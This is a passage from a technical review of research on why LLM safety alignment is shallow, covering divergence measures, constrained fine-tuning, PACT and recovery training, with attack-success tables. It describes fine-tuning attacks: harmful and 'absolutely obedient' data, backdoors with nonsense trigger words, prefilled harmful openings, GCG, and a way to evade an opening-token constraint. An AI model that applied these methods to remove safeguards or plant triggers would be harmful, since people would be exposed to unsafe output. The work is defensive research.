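Most studies of fine-tuning put the fine-tuned model first in the formula, which weights each token by the probability the fine-tuned model gives it. The divergence is large when the fine-tuned model has started to do something the aligned model rarely did. It is much less sensitive to behavior the model has stopped showing, because a token the fine-tuned model never chooses gets no weight.

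For late refusals, this is the wrong way round. After a compliant opening, the toy aligned model avoids harm 13% of the time. Suppose fine-tuning cuts this to 0.01%. With the fine-tuned model first, the divergence is still only 0.14, the limit worked out above. With the aligned model first, it is

$$0.87\ln\frac{0.87}{0.9999}+0.13\ln\frac{0.13}{0.0001}\approx0.81$$

and it keeps growing as the remaining chance of a safe response approaches zero. The reversed curve is better for finding out whether fine-tuning has removed an ability to recover, and the usual one is better for finding new behavior, such as abandoning a refusal. Plotting both would cost almost nothing, since they use the same probabilities.

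### Why averaging favors the opening

When a model changes how it begins its responses, the differences fall at the first few token positions, so they remain visible when the curve averages across responses. Later changes are harder to see because they can occur at different positions in different responses. For example, a harmfully fine-tuned model might abandon one refusal after eight tokens and another after forty, depending on where the first sentence ends.

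Suppose each refusal contains one point where the models differ sharply, with a divergence of 2, and the divergence is zero everywhere else. If these points are spread evenly over 50 positions, the average curve is flat at $2/50=0.04$, and almost nothing seems to have changed after the opening. Lining up the responses at the end of the first sentence, or plotting the highest values as well as the mean, would make these points visible.

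Responses also vary in length, so the average at later positions includes only the longer ones. If refusals are shorter than harmful answers, harmful answers make up a growing share of that average along the curve.

A per-token divergence curve also has sampling error. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that nobody can compute the exact divergence between two language models over whole responses. The standard estimate from sampled text is so noisy that it can be negative, which a true divergence never is. A per-token curve avoids some of this noise because researchers can sum exactly over the whole vocabulary at each position in a given text. But the average over a few hundred responses is still an estimate, and a few unusual responses can shift it.

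### Changes of style and format

Divergence counts every difference in wording, whether or not it affects safety. Suppose the aligned model starts 90% of its refusals with "I" and 10% with "Sorry", and fine-tuning reverses these shares. The divergence at the first token is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx1.76$$

This is more than the 1.50 in the toy example, where benign fine-tuning cut the refusal rate from 95% to 30%, but this model still refuses every time.

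In *ShallowDefend*, for example, models assess the conversation before they answer. The versions with and without safety training both diverged sharply from the base model at the first token and remained different from it throughout the response. Since this happened even without safety training, much of the divergence must come from this assess-first format. Only a comparison between the two trained versions, which share the format, isolates the effect of the safety training.

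Benign fine-tuning on SQL queries or chat summaries changes the format of responses a great deal, and harmful training answers have their own style. Some of the divergence that researchers attribute to lost safety may therefore come from changes in style. The amount of divergence is also an unreliable guide to how harmful a model is. In *HarmRLVR* (2025), one harmfully trained model was more harmful than another, although it had diverged less.

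### Base-favored tokens

A divergence adds up differences over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't identify which tokens changed. To get more detail, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, look at base-favored tokens, which the base model prefers more than the aligned model does. They treat these tokens as signs that safety training is incomplete at a given position.

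On harmful text, Bach and colleagues counted about 45 such tokens at the first three positions and 35 from position 15 onwards. On benign text, the counts were 30 and 25. The count falls for both kinds of text, so the decline isn't specific to safety. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the base model of a later release, Llama-3.1-8B, so part of the difference between the two models may not come from safety training.

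The cut-off is another difficulty. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a count of 45 covers only a small part of it. The paper's detection algorithm selects a fixed number of tokens with the largest logit gaps, and it would return that number even if the two models were almost identical.

The most frequent base-favored tokens were an end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks. Formatting differences between chat and base models would explain this more simply than incomplete safety training.

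In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang and colleagues measured the opposite gap, looking for tokens that the aligned model favors over the base model. In the aligned model's own safe responses, the top ten included "I", "provide" and "cannot", which are much more clearly connected to refusing. Raising the logits of the top 50 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had little effect. Blocking the top 50 raised the ASR only to 41.5%, so the model can often avoid harm without them. The measure averages each token's gap over all positions, so it can't show how deep in a response these tokens matter.

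Bach and colleagues also tested whether base-favored tokens cause unsafe behavior by lowering these tokens' logits at each step in proportion to the gap between the two models. After the first four tokens of a harmful response, this reduced the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. The aligned model apparently still leaned towards refusing at that point, but too weakly to refuse. A low divergence late in a response therefore doesn't mean that the model has no safety left.

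However, the intervention was strong enough that it could have made some responses harmless simply by disrupting the text. It increased divergence from the base model late in the response from about 0.5 to 6. Scores on standard benchmarks mostly changed by only one or two points, which is some evidence against such disruption, but those benchmarks don't test long answers to harmful requests.

A further result in the preprint *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* shows that the count of base-favored tokens is a poor measure of incomplete safety training. The team trained four models to suppress these tokens, which made the models considerably safer, but the tokens became more frequent. This follows from the definition, because lowering a token's probability in the aligned model makes the base model favor it by more. A high count can therefore indicate either unfinished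 or successful safety training.

The measure is also hard to apply to fine-tuned models. The preprint warns that training on a new task shifts the model's predictions in ways that interfere with detecting tokens that the base model favors. Before using their method to repair such models, the team trained them on math problems to match the original aligned model again. In a comparison of benign and harmful fine-tuning, this step would remove part of the change that researchers want to measure.

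### How to compare the two kinds of fine-tuning fairly

No published study appears to plot divergence for benign and harmful fine-tuning on the same texts at the same ASR. The toy example doesn't either, since its two fine-tuned models have ASRs of about 63% and 96%. Kazdan and colleagues came closest, finding that 100 harmful examples and a full set of ordinary ones did similar damage to Llama-3's safety, but they tested enforced openings and didn't plot divergence.

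A fair comparison of benign and harmful fine-tuning would train the same aligned model on datasets of the same size, with answers of similar length and style. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a starting point because it runs both kinds of fine-tuning over the same range of training settings. Its benign data come from BookCorpus, a collection of books, so they would still differ in format from harmful requests paired with answers.

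A third run could measure the effect of style by training the model on refusals and ordinary answers rewritten in the style of the other two datasets. If the resulting model stayed safe but diverged from the aligned model as much as the other two fine-tuned models did, divergence would be a poor sign of lost safety.

Researchers would then save each model often during training and pick versions with matching attack success rates (ASR), such as a pair at 20% and a pair at 40%. The judge would have to score the content of responses instead of searching for refusal phrases. Harmful training would need a low learning rate, since at the usual one the ASR can jump past both levels within a few updates.

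Harmful training reaches a given attack success rate much sooner than benign training. Comparing the two models at the same rate would therefore use a harmfully fine-tuned model that has had little training, perhaps too little to change its predictions for later tokens. A second comparison after equal numbers of updates would show what each kind of data does over a full run.

All the models would read the same fixed texts, which none of the fine-tuned models wrote:

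| Text | What divergence after the opening would measure |
|---|---|
| Refusals by the aligned model | Mainly whether fine-tuning has made the model more likely to abandon a refusal |
| Harmful answers | Mainly whether fine-tuning has removed late refusals |
| Ordinary answers to harmless requests | General changes in style and ability |

The harmful answers would be informative only if the aligned model sometimes recovers from them, so it would help to repeat the experiment with a model trained to recover. The plots should show both directions of the divergence and the spread between responses. Repeating both the benign and harmful fine-tuning runs several times would show how much of a gap is due to chance. The models should also continue the text freely from a few positions, so that a judge can check whether differences in probability lead to differences in harm.

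If harmful fine-tuning mainly changes the opening of a response, the benign and harmful curves, measured on refusals, should nearly coincide after the first few tokens. If it also changes later tokens, the harmful curve should stay higher there, even when both models have the same attack success rate (ASR). A gap that appears when the models are matched by number of updates, but not when they are matched by ASR, would suggest that harmful data damage safety faster and further, but in much the same way.

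## Whether protecting the opening tokens during fine-tuning keeps a model safe

Divergence curves and gradient plots show where fine-tuning changes a model, but not which changes make it refuse less. A more direct test is to train the model on the same data while keeping its predictions for the opening tokens close to the aligned model's and leaving later tokens almost unconstrained. If changes to the opening tokens cause the loss of refusals, the model should stay safe.

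Qi and colleagues ran this test with constrained fine-tuning, which slows learning at chosen positions in the response.

### How the constraint works

Their method replaces the usual loss with

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

averaged over the dataset, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The number $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. As it approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning.

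The gradient is easier to interpret. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives the target token, divided by the probability that the aligned model gives it. The gradient at position $t$ is then the ordinary one multiplied by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

Before training, the two models are identical, so $r_t=1$ and $w_t=1$ at every position. As the model learns the target token, $r_t$ rises and the weight falls, faster where the constraint is stronger:

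| Rise in the target token's probability | Weight at strength 0.1 | Weight at strength 0.5 | Weight at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100 times | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

Qi and colleagues set the strength to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 for all later tokens, which therefore train almost normally. The lower strength on the first token probably helps with tasks whose answers start unusually, such as database queries. If a task needs a first token to become 500 times more likely, the weight at that point is about 0.09 with a strength of 0.5, but practically zero with a strength of 2.

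They also derive the loss from a reinforcement learning problem that rewards the model for fitting the new data and subtracts a penalty of $\beta_t D_t$ at each position, where $D_t$ is the per-token divergence from the aligned model and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly that divergence is penalized.

In practice, though, the constraint only slows the change. The weight is never negative, so each training example still pushes the model toward its own target tokens. If an early update has already damaged the refusals, no part of the loss restores them.

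### Results on Llama-2

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs. The task score measures overlap with the reference answer for SAMSum and SQL, and accuracy for the GSM8K math problems.

| Training data | ASR, standard | ASR, constrained | Task score, standard | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | | |
| "Absolutely obedient agent" examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | | |
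| Backdoor examples, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | | |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The backdoor examples pair 100 harmful requests with refusals and another 100 with harmful answers. Only the requests in the second group include three nonsense words. A model trained on these examples looks safe until someone adds those words to a request.

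The constraint prevented most of the damage from all three attacks. It reduced performance only slightly on SAMSum and SQL, but more on GSM8K. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% and hardly damaged safety, and the constraint removed about a quarter of that gain. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT had no such loss on GSM8K, and its attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 1.9% with the constraint, compared with 81.6% without it.

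### Which part of the method protects the model

The main runs combined the constraint with a ten-step warmup. Qi and colleagues also tested removing the warmup and, separately, applying the constraint with the same strength at every position. The table gives the resulting ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Training data | Strong at opening | Strong at opening, no warmup | 0.1 everywhere | 0.5 everywhere | 2 everywhere |
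|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 4.6% | 29.1% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| Obedience examples | 8.1% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| SAMSum | 3.2% | 23.1% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context | 3.2% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

For harmful examples, the most informative comparison is between the main setting and a strength of 0.1 everywhere. Both runs use a warmup and treat every token after the fifth identically, so they differ only in how tightly they constrain the first five tokens. The ASR is 4.6% in the main setting and 86.2% with a strength of 0.1 everywhere. This is strong causal evidence that, in this setup, harmful training removes refusals through its effect on the opening tokens.

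The model still mostly refused after 25 passes of almost normal training on the later tokens of harmful answers. This training could have changed the opening too, because all positions share the same weights.

The SAMSum result is much weaker evidence. Applying a constraint of strength 0.1 to every token reduced the ASR to 3.9%, and a warmup with no constraint reduced it to 3.8%. Without the warmup, protecting the opening tokens did almost nothing (23.1%, compared with 23.4% for standard fine-tuning). The improvement on SAMSum therefore comes from the warmup, not from protecting the opening. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, likewise argue that poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of updates often cause the safety problems that people blame on harmless data.

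The opposite happened on SQL, where the constraint alone reduced the ASR to 2.0%. This may be because most of these queries begin with the same word. The model learns that word within a few updates, and the weight at the first token then drops for the whole dataset. Chat summaries often begin with different names, so the weight would take longer to drop. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Protecting the model against the harmful and obedience examples requires both the constraint and a warmup. The constraint has no effect on the first update, when every token's weight is 1, and a few full-sized updates are enough to undo most of Llama-2's refusals. The warmup keeps these early updates small until the constraint takes effect.

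Stronger constraints on all tokens aren't a good alternative. A strength of 2 everywhere was the safest setting against harmful examples, but accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%, below the 25.5% that the model scored before fine-tuning. A strength of 0.5 everywhere gave an ASR of 7.2% after harmful examples, with a GSM8K accuracy of 34.8%. The ablations don't include a strong constraint on the later tokens with a weak one at the opening, which would show whether protecting the opening is the only way to prevent the damage or just a way to do so with little loss of accuracy.

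### What happens after the opening

ASR measures harm in responses that the model writes from the first token. It is still partly a test of the later tokens, because a model that often began with a refusal and then complied would have a high ASR. If the constrained model opened with a refusal on 95% of requests after harmful training, its total ASR of 4.6% would mean that at most about 5% of those refusals turned into fully harmful answers.

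The amount of data may explain why this result seems to conflict with the evidence that harmful training changes later tokens. Kazdan and colleagues found that an aligned opening kept Llama-3 fairly safe after training on 100 harmful examples, the number used here, but not after 1,000 or more. Masking the loss on the first five tokens helped only slightly when the training data contained 22,000 harmful answers. Protecting the opening seems to work when the harmful dataset is small.

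The older Llama-2 result from Leong and colleagues is harder to reconcile, because fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples made that model abandon many of the refusals it was given to continue. Perhaps learning to comply at the start of a response also weakens refusals later in it, in which case the constraint would prevent both changes. Giving the constrained model the same refusals to continue would test this.

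A low ASR also doesn't show how the constrained model would continue a harmful opening, because the model rarely writes one. The model was trained on harmful answers with almost no constraint on the later tokens, so it could have lost any tendency to return to refusing without the ASR showing it.

*LookAhead Tuning* includes a test of this kind, but only after benign training. The test used Llama-2-7B-Chat again and forced responses to begin with the first three tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows the published safety rates converted to ASR.

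| Training method | SAMSum, free response | SAMSum, harmful opening | GSM8K, free response | GSM8K, harmful opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.6% | 9.7% | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| Standard | 30.9% | 69.4% | 3.3% | 53.0% |
| Constrained | 30.3% | 63.9% | 1.2% | 49.7% |
| Start of the answer added to the prompt | 5.2% | 50.6% | 1.5% | 39.4% |
| Stock phrase added to prompt and answer | 3.3% | 43.3% | 0.6% | 37.6% |

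Math training barely affected free responses but raised the attack success rate after a harmful opening from 9.7% to 53.0%. Benign fine-tuning can evidently make a model less able to stop after it has begun a harmful answer, even when it still refuses ordinary harmful requests. The constraint hardly helped, which makes sense because it protects the model's predictions at the start of math answers, not after the first three tokens of a harmful one. Three tokens is a short opening, so this test still concerns the early part of the response.

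The constraint also failed on free responses after fine-tuning on SAMSum. The description of these runs doesn't mention a warmup, and the result matches what Qi and colleagues found without a warmup.

The methods in the last two rows also protect the opening, but by changing the data instead of the loss. The first adds the first six tokens of each training answer to the end of its prompt. The second adds a stock phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", to both the prompt and the start of the answer. In both cases the model can copy the opening from the prompt, so it has little to learn there. The test prompts stay unchanged.

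After fine-tuning on SAMSum, both methods kept free responses much safer than standard training did and lost less than two points on the task. Their results are better evidence than the constraint's that unexpected openings cause much of the damage from narrow benign tasks. A string of random letters worked nearly as well as the stock phrase, which suggests that the opening's predictability matters rather than its friendly tone. But after a harmful opening, these models were also far less safe than before fine-tuning.

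### Protecting chosen words at every position

A defender can protect the words that refusals use, wherever they occur, instead of the first five positions. Wang and colleagues do this in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* with a method called PACT. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) describes a similar method that constrains the logits of a preset list of safety tokens.

PACT protects 50 "safety tokens", the ones that the aligned model favors most over the base model. To see how fine-tuning affects these tokens, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems mixed with harmful examples. The tokens' average probability on harmful requests fell during training, and so did the share of safe responses. This correlation is to be expected, because the list includes "I" and "cannot", which a model uses less when it refuses less.

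PACT then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in S}q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

$S$ is the list of safety tokens, $T$ is the number of response positions, and $\lambda$ is 3 in the main experiments. $p_t$ is the fine-tuned model's distribution over the tokens in $S$, and $q_t$ is the aligned model's. PACT weights $q_t$ toward the tokens that safety training raised most. The aligned model comes first in this divergence, so the penalty is sensitive to refusal words that the fine-tuned model has stopped using.

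To keep harmful training answers from weakening this reference, PACT mixes in predictions the aligned model makes without the prompt. A formula sets their weight at each position, keeping it between 27% and 73% early in the response and gradually reducing it later.

In the main experiments, each model trained on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. SST-2 is a sentiment task, and AG News is a news classification task. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It also includes results from a rerun of the constraint that Qi and colleagues proposed.

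| Model and task | Before | Standard | Constrained opening | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 7.0% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 7.0% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 16.0% | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

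PACT did better than the constrained opening in every case, usually with little loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 80.9% with PACT and 81.7% with standard training. With the constrained opening it scored 56.0%, no better than before fine-tuning.

The constraint's poor results here seriously limit how far the earlier success with Llama-2 can be generalized. These runs had five times as many harmful examples and thousands of small updates instead of a few dozen, and a constraint that only slows learning should protect less in a longer run. Guo and colleagues saw a similar decline in benign fine-tuning, where LoRA and a training method that avoids sharp changes in the loss both helped with small datasets but protected less with larger ones. The setup Wang and colleagues describe also has no warmup, and the models differ, so the cause remains uncertain. The failure could be in the opening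 tokens, the later tokens or both.

The measured attack success rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. After GSM8K training with the opening tokens constrained, the attack success rate against Qwen was 80.0% on HarmBench but only 10.9% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

PACT's success might suggest that the choice of words matters more than position, but its own ablations don't support this well. Wang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen and AG News:

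| Penalty | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|
| Divergence over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| Safety tokens only | 69.0% |
| With weights for each token | 51.5% |
| With predictions made without the prompt | 10.5% |
| With those predictions fading at later positions | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens reduced the ASR by only four points on this benchmark, though by more on the other two. The largest gain came from improving the reference on harmful examples. Nobody tested that improved reference with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, so the gain may not depend on restricting the penalty to safety tokens.

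Position also matters in PACT, although the method is designed around words. Keeping the no-prompt predictions at full strength for more of the response improved safety at first, but extending this from 8 to 128 tokens made little difference. Wang and colleagues connect this to the refusal prefix, which usually appears within the first five to ten tokens. Much of PACT's benefit therefore seems to come from the opening of the response.

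The experiments with PACT provide little evidence about whether it prevents damage from benign fine-tuning. When Qwen was trained on AG News without harmful examples, standard fine-tuning raised its HarmBench ASR only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so there was almost no damage to prevent. The experiments also don't establish how PACT affects later tokens, because Wang and colleagues tracked the logits of the safety tokens only at the first four positions and had each model generate its own opening in the safety tests.

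Both defenses also require control over training. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose them, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave them out. Even a customer who can't change the loss might get around a constraint on the first five tokens by writing training answers that begin with a normal refusal and then comply. The aligned model already begins its refusals this way, so the constraint would have little effect. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may adapt to their method.

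## Whether training a model to recover from a harmful opening survives later fine-tuning

Constrained fine-tuning protects a model only when the defender controls the training. A defense built into the model before release could also protect it after people download the weights, provided it survives any further training they do. The account of shallow alignment suggests training the model on responses that start harmfully and then turn to refusal, which ordinary safety data may lack.

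### How recovery examples work

Qi and colleagues did this with 256 harmful requests that don't appear in their test sets. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote a refusal $r$ to each request $x$, and a jailbroken copy of the same model wrote a harmful answer $h$. In a recovery example, the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer come before the refusal, and the model learns to produce the refusal from that point. The objective is

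$$L(\theta)=-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\leq k})\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

Half the time, $k$ is 0 and the example is an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model isn't trained to produce the harmful tokens that precede it. In the second term, $x'$ is an ordinary Alpaca instruction and $y'$ is the answer Llama-2-7B-Chat gave before this training. This term helps preserve the model's ordinary behavior. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2.

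In the training text, the first step of a set of harmful instructions breaks off mid-sentence and is followed by "I cannot fulfill your request." Developers have to construct this text because it makes little sense as English.

Recovery examples should change the model's behavior further into the response than ordinary safety training does, because their loss peaks later. A model that has started a harmful answer gives a very low probability to "I", the first word of the refusal, so the loss at that token is high. The peak is at the first token in ordinary safety training, but at position $k+1$ in a recovery example. Because $k$ varies, the peaks are spread over roughly the first hundred positions.

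Qi and colleagues couldn't repeat Meta's original safety training, so they trained the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat further, with ten passes over the 256 examples. At the later tokens of harmful answers, the deepened model diverged much more from the base model than the original chat model did. It also recovered far more often from harmful openings. ASR fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with the first 40. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures general quality by comparing a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

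The deepened model was also safer against attacks that don't write any of the response. One of these, GCG, searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model comply. GCG's ASR on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, a much smaller drop than for harmful openings.

### Fine-tuning the deepened model

Qi and colleagues then ran the same fine-tuning on the deepened model as on the original. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) when the models answer freely. The constrained runs include the warmup.

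| Fine-tuning data | Original, standard | Deepened, standard | Original, constrained | Deepened, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Backdoor examples, with the trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |

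With standard fine-tuning, deepening cut the ASR by 91% after SAMSum and 75% after SQL, but by only 38% after harmful examples, 32% after identity-shifting examples and 12% after backdoor examples. It did not reduce performance on the fine-tuning tasks. The deepened model scored 52.4 on SAMSum, for instance, compared with 51.7 for the original.

Training a model to recover from a harmful opening may work best when later fine-tuning has disturbed only the opening of its responses. On this reading, fine-tuning on chat summaries makes the model lose its refusal prefix on some harmful requests, but the recovery training lets it begin refusing a few tokens later. Harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's behavior at those later tokens, so the model is less able to recover.

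The results fit this reading, but they also fit others. A ten-step warmup alone kept the original model about as safe on these two tasks as deepening did, so damage from these narrow tasks is evidently easy to prevent, even by methods that have nothing to do with depth. The ASR also doesn't show whether a model started to comply and then recovered or never lost its refusal prefix. Half of the draws in the deepening stage were ordinary refusals, which may have made the usual opening harder for later fine-tuning to remove. Counting how many of the safe responses begin with compliance would separate the two explanations, but the published results give only the ASR.

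Combining deepening with the constraint didn't help consistently. The ASR fell further after identity-shifting examples and all three benign tasks, but was slightly higher after harmful and backdoor examples. Deepening mattered more when the constrained runs had no warmup. The ASR after harmful examples was then 9.4% for the deepened model and 29.1% for the original, and after identity-shifting examples it was 28.8% and 69.6%. The deepened model's refusals therefore seem to withstand large early updates better, except in the backdoor runs, where its ASR was 16.4% and the original's was 9.7%.

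### Whether the gain comes from depth

The deepened model also had more safety training than the original, and that alone might have made it safer. To separate this effect from that of learning to recover, researchers need a control model trained on the same requests and refusals without the harmful openings.

There is strong evidence that depth matters for recovery itself. Qi and colleagues varied the maximum length of the harmful openings used in training and kept the same 256 examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after harmful openings of different lengths.

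| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 8.8% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

A model trained only on harmful openings of up to 5 tokens recovered well after 5 tokens and poorly after 40. If extra safety training were responsible for the recovery, the three trained models should have recovered about equally well at every length.

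Lyu and colleagues ran the control, using the same safety data and Llama-2-7B-Chat. After a 25-token harmful opening, the attack success rate was 75.3% for the model trained only on ordinary refusals and 3.8% for the model trained to refuse after a 50-token harmful opening.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on four models with a larger dataset of 2,000 harmful requests and 4,000 ordinary conversations. The recovery examples had harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. The table gives the ASR after a harmful opening.

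| Model | Before | Ordinary refusals | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |

Training on ordinary refusals barely helped three of the models and made Llama-2 much worse. The ordinary conversations in the training mix may have eliminated Llama-2's few late refusals, much as math training did in *LookAhead Tuning*.

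These controls show where the ability to recover comes from, but not why the deepened model stayed safer after later fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks from their study, and Lyu and colleagues don't fine-tune the control model afterwards in their main experiments. So it's unknown whether training on 256 ordinary refusals would also have cut the ASR after fine-tuning on SAMSum from 23.4% to about 2%.

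There is some reason to doubt that recovery training survives later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues gave one version of Llama-3.1 extra safety training on 256 examples, and its ASR still reached 85.7% after benign fine-tuning. However, their fine-tuning was much harsher than a run on SAMSum, and they used a different model. A direct test would take little work, because it needs only the control model that Lyu and colleagues trained and the fine-tuning runs that Qi and colleagues described.

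### Whether harmful training overwrites the recovery behavior

The published figures show that harmful fine-tuning does at least some of its damage by weakening the deepened model's recovery behavior. Qi and colleagues don't, however, report how the model responds to forced harmful openings after fine-tuning.

Before fine-tuning, the deepened model produced harm after 3% to 5% of harmful openings of up to 40 tokens. If that rate had held, the ASR after fine-tuning could not have been much above 5%, even if every response had opened harmfully. The measured ASR was 55.2%. If all of that harm followed harmful openings, the model failed to recover from at least 55.2% of them. The earlier rate could have held only if much of the harm followed refusals, which would also be a change in the later tokens.

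One weakness in this argument is that the tests before fine-tuning used openings written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the fine-tuned model writes its own, which may be harder to recover from. But this mismatch seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

The same calculation applies to fine-tuning on the identity-shifting examples, which left an ASR of 53.9%. These examples contain no harmful answers, but they must also have overwritten much of the recovery behavior. The dataset was 100 examples about obedience, repeated 25 times, so the result supports the suggestion that concentrated training on obedience affects the whole response.

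Some protection survived, since the original model reached 88.9% after fine-tuning on the same harmful examples. It is unclear whether the deepened model kept part of its ability to recover or just a refusal prefix that is more resistant to fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on harmful data should weaken recovery directly. If the original model gives a token in the middle of a harmful answer a probability of 0.98, the gradient on that token's logit is only $0.98-1=-0.02$. If the deepened model gives half of its probability to breaking off with a refusal, the same token has a probability of only 0.49, and the gradient is $0.49-1=-0.51$, about 25 times as large. The same can happen wherever the model might break off, which after recovery training is almost anywhere in the first hundred tokens. Harmful training therefore pushes strongly against the recovery behavior until the model has stopped breaking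 off.

Fine-tuning on ordinary answers creates much less of this pressure, because the deepened model does not tend to interrupt a chat summary with a refusal. This would explain why deepening holds up better against benign data, but it is still an inference because the published gradient plots cover only the original model.

Benign training might still weaken a model's ability to recover as a side effect. In *LookAhead Tuning*, math training made the original Llama-2 much less able to stop after a harmful opening, while its free responses stayed almost as safe as before. The deepened model could therefore have lost much of its ability to recover even though its ASR after SAMSum was 2.1%, because the loss would show up in free responses only if the model often opened them harmfully.

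### Completing unfinished safety training

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports both kinds of test for the same models, though its fine-tuning tests use only benign data. Its method, targeted completion, starts from the tokens that the base model favors over the aligned model. On 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, it finds the 100 tokens with the largest gap at each position and penalizes the square of their logits. At the same time, the model learns to match a teacher whose logits are

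$$z_{\text{teacher}}=1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}}-0.2\,z_{\text{base}}$$

This exaggerates whatever safety training did. If the aligned model gives a token a logit of 5 and the base model gives it 3, the teacher gives it 5.4. If the aligned model gives it 3 and the base model gives it 5, the teacher gives it 2.6.

For the fine-tuning test, the team trained each model for one pass over Dolly with LoRA. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on AdvBench.

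| Model | Harmful opening, original | Harmful opening, completed | After Dolly, original | After Dolly, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |

The method improved every model on both tests, but the relative improvement was always larger on harmful openings. Llama-2 gained most on both tests and Qwen2.5 least, so recovery and durability may be correlated, though four models are too few to establish this.

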